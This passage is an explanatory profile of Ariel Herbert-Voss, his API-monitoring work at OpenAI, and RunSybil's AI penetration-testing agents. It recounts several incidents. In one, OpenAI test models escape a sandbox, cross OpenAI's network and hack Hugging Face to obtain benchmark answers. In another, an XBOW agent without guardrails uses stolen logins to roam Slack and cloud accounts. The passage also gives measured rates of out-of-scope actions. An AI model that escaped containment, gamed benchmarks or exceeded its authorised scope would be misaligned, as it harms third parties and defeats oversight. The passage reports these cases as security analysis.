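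It is unclear how much of this was Herbert-Voss's work. He is 32nd of the paper's 58 authors, which does not show what he worked on. He probably contributed to the analysis, since it follows the method of the GPT-3 assessment he had conducted, uses the same tiers of threat actor, and refers readers to that assessment. In an interview with the technology talk show TBPN on 19 March 2026, he called himself "a core researcher" on both GPT-3 and Codex. That description is generous for GPT-3, since the GPT-3 paper credits him with analysing threats and not with building the model.

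### Watching the API

He also told TBPN that he built OpenAI's first system for monitoring whether API customers followed the terms of service. He is the only source for this claim, though it fits his other work. The system can be roughly dated from *The AI That Found A Bug In The World’s Most Audited Code*, in which his OpenAI colleague Matt Knight recalls joining in June 2020, just as the company was launching a preview of GPT-3 on the API. The API let OpenAI see what customers were doing with the model and cut them off.

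In the interview he said the demos that had led to his job were things he would have built when he was "a miscreant" on the internet. Through the API he could now see what real customers were asking for, but this was harder to interpret than he had hoped.

The case he remembers came up during an anonymised review of the model's outputs. Somebody was trying to lock a file system by encrypting its files so that nobody could open them without a key. They could have been a student learning how encryption works or someone writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The code may be the same in both cases, and the request did not show the facts that would distinguish them, which are who owns the files and whether the owner will get the key. He did not say which model this was or when it happened, but the Codex tests confirm that a model of the period could easily write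 such code.

He said OpenAI's idea at the time was to monitor customers and block those who did something bad. He came to think that the company could not "play whack a mole" with a technology spreading so quickly. OpenAI could block attackers only after recognising them, and the file system case showed that a reviewer might read the evidence and still not know. Blocking everyone who makes an ambiguous request would shut out students and security professionals, but by the time the company has proof, the attacker may already have the code. A blocked attacker can also open another account or switch to a downloadable model that nobody monitors, and users of the forums described in the Codex paper were already most interested in downloadable models.

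By this argument, monitoring cannot be the only defence, but it can still be useful. An anonymised review removes much of the context that could reveal intent, such as a customer's earlier requests. Anthropic's later study of banned accounts shows that a company with more context can identify some attackers. Attackers also lose time and money with each ban, though less when they can easily get other models.

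A related problem was that some customers used a model's answers to train a copy, a kind of model theft he had described in 2018 that is now usually called distillation. He told TBPN that he had dealt with it before, presumably at OpenAI, and that "everybody" does it. He considers it less serious than stealing the model itself, because he thinks a copy is always worse than the original. This isn't always true, because the copier can add other training data, but a copy trained only on the answers will usually lack some of the original's abilities.

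### Leaving OpenAI

He told TBPN that he left OpenAI "in part" because it had no good answer for what to do once "the bad guys have access to everything". His own answer was to "get offensive with it", meaning that defenders should attack their own systems and fix the flaws they find. According to Goldman, Herbert-Voss had begun to see by 2022 how quickly hacking abilities could develop once powerful language models were widely available, which led him to leave and start RunSybil as a research project.

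The two accounts are consistent, but both date from the week in March 2026 when he was publicising RunSybil's new funding and had reason to present his departure as the beginning of the company. The Codex paper lends earlier support to the worry itself, having warned in 2021 that monitoring might fall behind. "In part" also allows for other reasons, which he did not give.

Herbert-Voss probably left OpenAI in 2022, though the exact date is not known. He told TBPN that he joined in 2019 and stayed for three years. A report from November 2019 still listed him only at Harvard, so three full years from then would end in late 2022. If he was counting 2019, 2020 and 2021 as the three years, he could have left at the end of 2021. He was probably still at OpenAI in the summer of 2021, because the Codex paper from that July lists him there and marks five other authors as having since moved to Anthropic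 or Zipline.

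## RunSybil and AI-run penetration testing, 2023–2026

Herbert-Voss started RunSybil as a research project after leaving OpenAI. In 2023 he founded the company with Vlad Ionescu, who had led red teams at Meta. Their product, Sybil, is a group of AI agents that attack a customer's running software, with permission, and report how they got in. The product is based on Herbert-Voss's conclusion at OpenAI that defenders should attack their own systems before someone else does.

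### Founding, funding and customers

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a research paper published two years before the company's publicity campaign, lists Herbert-Voss as its 24th author. It gives his affiliations as "Sybil" and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and also lists another author, Justin Tienken-Harder, at Sybil. Herbert-Voss therefore had a tie to Scale AI after founding RunSybil, a fact the 2026 coverage omits.

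The benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to turn what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The paper also presents a way to remove such knowledge from a model, but warns that removing security knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. It suggests that developers could give approved security professionals the unrestricted version.

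On 18 March 2026 RunSybil announced that it had raised $40 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, whose founder, Vinod Khosla, had backed OpenAI in 2019. The other investors included S32, Conviction, Elad Gil and the Anthology Fund, which belongs to Anthropic and Menlo Ventures. Individual investors included Jeff Dean of Google and Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks. TBPN Digest also lists Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper introduced the panda image that Herbert-Voss later showed to hackers in Las Vegas. RunSybil did not disclose its valuation.

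Goldman names Cursor, Notion, Turbopuffer, Baseten and Thinking Machines Lab as customers. RunSybil says it also works for large financial institutions and Fortune 500 companies, which it declined to identify. In *RunSybil*, a product review updated in August 2026, Cankurt lists the same five customers and notes that the company publishes no prices and sells only through a scheduled demonstration.

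The five named customers are technology firms, but Herbert-Voss told TBPN that he was aiming at large companies with decades-old code. He doubts that small companies will pay, because he thinks people do not buy security voluntarily and a start-up that spends $20 to $200 a month on an AI tool will balk at paying extra to secure what it builds. He sees a political obstacle at large companies, where security teams fear that the product will replace them. RunSybil therefore sends engineers to work alongside these teams and win their trust.

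### How Sybil works

Sybil does black-box testing, which means it works only from what an outsider could see and never reads the source code. A coordinating agent divides the work among specialised ones. A discovery agent maps the system by looking for its pages, its login screens and the addresses where it accepts requests, including some the owner may have forgotten. Other agents log in as ordinary users or form and test hypotheses about possible flaws, for example that a page meant for administrators also opens for ordinary users. If a test succeeds, the agents can use the access they gained to look further.

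RunSybil has published an example from a financial platform, which Cankurt summarises. Sybil exploited a fairly minor flaw and used the access to probe hidden parts of the system. There it found a second flaw that let anyone retrieve all the customer records with a single request and no login. A tool that rated each flaw separately might have ranked the first one low.

Conventional scanners, like those in the Codex tests, can find only what their rules describe. Tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code Security read the source code, usually before the software goes live. Herbert-Voss compares reading source code to studying dinosaur bones, which show the animal's structure but not its muscles, feathers or behaviour. The comparison is fair, because whether a program exposes data can depend on its settings, on who has which permissions and on the other programs it talks to, much of which is not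 in the code. But Sybil, which tests software from the outside, has gaps too. Cankurt points out that it cannot check dormant code, flawed components that enter while the software is being built, or paths it fails to discover. A company with the money would want both kinds of tool.

### The evidence that it works

In 2025 Will Knight of Wired watched Sybil attack two websites, but the tests proved little. Its agents spent about ten minutes on a very simple site and found nothing, which could mean that the site was secure or that they had missed something. They then broke into a dummy shop that belonged to Herbert-Voss and had known flaws. This showed that they could carry out an attack from start to finish, but the company's own founder had supplied the target.

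Wired reported a stronger case in January 2026. The founders said that in November 2025 Sybil had found a customer exposing confidential data through GraphQL, a language that programs use to request data from an API. They said they searched for a description of the problem and found none. If none existed, a scanner would have had no rule for it, and Sybil must have worked out the problem from how the system behaved. But the founders are the only source for this, and the customer is anonymous. The models' training data may also have included a description that the founders missed.

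RunSybil's most quoted figure is that customers saw 90% fewer false positives than with standard scanners. This is plausible, because Sybil confirms a flaw by exploiting it, but the figure doesn't count the flaws Sybil misses. If a scanner produces 200 warnings, of which 40 are real, a tool that cuts the 160 false positives to 16 achieves the 90% reduction whether it finds all 40 real flaws or only ten. Cankurt notes that the figure comes from the vendor, not an independent benchmark, and advises buyers to count missed flaws on their own systems.

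Customers have also reported critical flaws that earlier penetration tests and bug bounties missed, according to SiliconANGLE's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security with AI agents* (2026). Herbert-Voss told TBPN that Sybil had repeatedly found decade-old authentication flaws (mistakes in how a system checks who someone is) and earned good bounties for them. Bounties are better evidence than a vendor's percentage, because a company that pays one has usually confirmed the flaw itself. A list of the bounties would let outsiders judge how serious the flaws were.

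No independent benchmark of Sybil appears to be public, although researchers have shown how to run one. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals, six existing AI agents and a new agent of their own test the same university network of about 8,000 machines. Using the same network for every tester makes it possible to see what each one missed that another found.

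### Rivals

Khosla told Goldman that this part of the market had little competition, though he expected established companies such as Palo Alto Networks to enter it eventually. Herbert-Voss went further and told SiliconANGLE that RunSybil was "the first to provide comprehensive black-box testing using AI". Both statements are hard to reconcile with XBOW, which also sells AI agents for penetration testing. In 2025 its agents reached the top of the US leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The agents had submitted 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

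XBOW's result is also better evidence than anything RunSybil has published, since the ranking came from a third party and the agents competed with human hackers. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works at XBOW, credited the practice of having an ordinary program with fixed rules, never a language model, decide whether a vulnerability is real. In one such check, XBOW hides a secret string where no outsider should be able to read it, and the program accepts the agent's report only if the agent retrieves the string.

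Other companies sell similar services. Y Combinator's *Hex Security* describes agents that run penetration tests around the clock. Travis Lanham of Armadin said in an interview published by Kleiner Perkins that a human-led assessment might cover 1% of a company's attack surface (all the places where someone could try to get in) and that Armadin could cover 100%. Nobody can check the 100% figure without a complete list of those places. Five months before Khosla's remark, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reported that Cyberspike, in China, had released Villager, a penetration testing tool that uses a DeepSeek model to automate whole chains of attack.

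Khosla had an obvious reason to describe the field as empty, having just led the investment in RunSybil. Khosla could defend that description by pointing out that the AI laboratories' own security products mostly analyze source code, which is a different job. That distinction was reasonable in March 2026, but it protects RunSybil less now that the laboratories' general models can attack a running network without a specialist company's software. RunSybil could still sell the work around the model, such as keeping agents within agreed limits, confirming what they find and producing the reports that auditors want. Its founders already emphasize the reports.

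### Herbert-Voss on attack and defence

In the January article, RunSybil's founders warned that attackers could gain an advantage in the near term. Attackers can try a new model on the day it comes out and need only one way in, while defenders have to find the flaws, decide which matter and fix them without breaking anything. Two months later, Herbert-Voss told TBPN that the outcome would depend on how fast each side could attack and deploy software.

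His case for continuous testing follows from this. Most companies pay for a penetration test once or twice a year. If a company tests once a year and a programmer introduces a flaw on a random day, six months will pass on average before the next test. Testing every new version of the software could cut that to hours. Herbert-Voss wants security to be "a permanent capability" built into how companies work instead of an occasional project. But finding flaws faster helps only if someone repairs them faster. Cankurt warns that without a person responsible for new findings, continuous testing can produce "an unattended security queue".

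His most debatable view is that hacking will not get harder even if AI writes more secure code. He argues that many flaws, such as the GraphQL exposure, lie in how systems behave and interact, so improving each piece of code does not remove them. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for using AI to help write software that is secure by design, so that common kinds of flaw never get in. She expects this to favour defenders in the long run. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Song is describing what could happen once companies have replaced much of their software, while RunSybil's customers will be running decades-old systems for years. Even so, removing one kind of flaw leaves attackers with fewer to choose from, so hacking should get at least somewhat harder.

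All of these views favour RunSybil's business, which is a reason to check them against evidence from people who do not sell penetration tests. If speed decides the outcome, companies need continuous tests, and if secure code does not help, they will keep needing them. The views could still be right, and Herbert-Voss was worrying about attackers with access to powerful models before he had anything to sell.

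### What models did unaided in 2026

The first such evidence came from an accident. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its infrastructure. OpenAI then found that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing them on a hacking benchmark and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse.

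Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that the models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a test environment with no direct internet connection. They then crossed OpenAI's corporate network to reach the internet and combined stolen credentials with other flaws to get into Hugging Face. They were looking for the benchmark's answers, which Hugging Face stored. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan that the models had never departed from the goal they were given and had only found an unexpected way to reach it.

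The breach supports Herbert-Voss on most points. The models combined several weaknesses, as Sybil is meant to do, and the stolen credentials would have been useful no matter how well Hugging Face had written its code. But the escape is evidence for Song, because it depended on a software flaw, without which the models would have had to find another way out.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. But when its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, the models' safeguards hindered them, so they used GLM 5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. Li and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2024, that restrictions meant for attackers can hold back defenders. After the breach, OpenAI argued that models capable of such attacks could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine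 speed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). This is essentially RunSybil's argument, with automatic repair added.

The second piece of evidence was a controlled test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which builds simulated company networks and measures whether models can break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

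GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median cost was $168, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company might notice an intruder within five hours, as Hugging Face noticed one.

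These numbers are a strong argument against annual testing. At $168 an attempt, an attacker with access to such a model could target a different company every day for a year for about $61,000. The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The results fit less well with the view that better security will not make hacking harder. Zero Energy's defences stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach, although newer models overcame them within months.

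The models still have limits. OpenAI puts a model in its "Critical" category if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and the AI Security Institute considers its own results consistent with the rating. The security company Irregular tested the same model on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

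### Attack agents on live systems

More capable models make Sybil more effective but also make its mistakes more damaging. Goldman describes Sybil as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in live applications "without humans in the loop". In November 2025, on Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025), the hosts called putting a "hacker AI" into a customer's working systems "terrifying" and asked how a vendor could guarantee that it would not delete a critical server or overload a service while exploring.

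XBOW said in July 2026 that it had had an accident of this kind seven months earlier, when it forgot to switch on its guardrails during a laboratory test. The agent got into a system and took login details, which it used to explore the target's Slack workspace and Amazon cloud accounts.

A penetration test is legal because the owner has agreed to it, and the agreement covers some systems and actions but not others. An agent that strays outside this scope may be attacking someone who never gave permission. In tests by the AI Security Institute, which Axios reported in the same article as the XBOW accident, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a forbidden or out-of-scope action in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If an agent had the first rate and ran once a day, with each run independent of the others, the chance of at least one attempt within 30 days would be

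$$1 - (1 - 0.126)^{30} \approx 98\%.$$

The rates come from evaluations in which cheating could help the model succeed, so they may be much lower in a commercial product. The calculation still shows that telling an agent to stay within scope is not enough when it runs every day. Something outside the model, such as a network filter that allows connections only to the agreed systems, has to block forbidden actions.

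Cankurt recommends starting with one application and test accounts, agreeing in advance on forbidden actions and data, and delaying continuous testing until the customer understands how the agent behaves and cleans up after itself. Testing a separate copy of the system is even safer, because the agent cannot damage the real one. But the copy may have different settings, permissions and connections, which is where Herbert-Voss argues many flaws occur.
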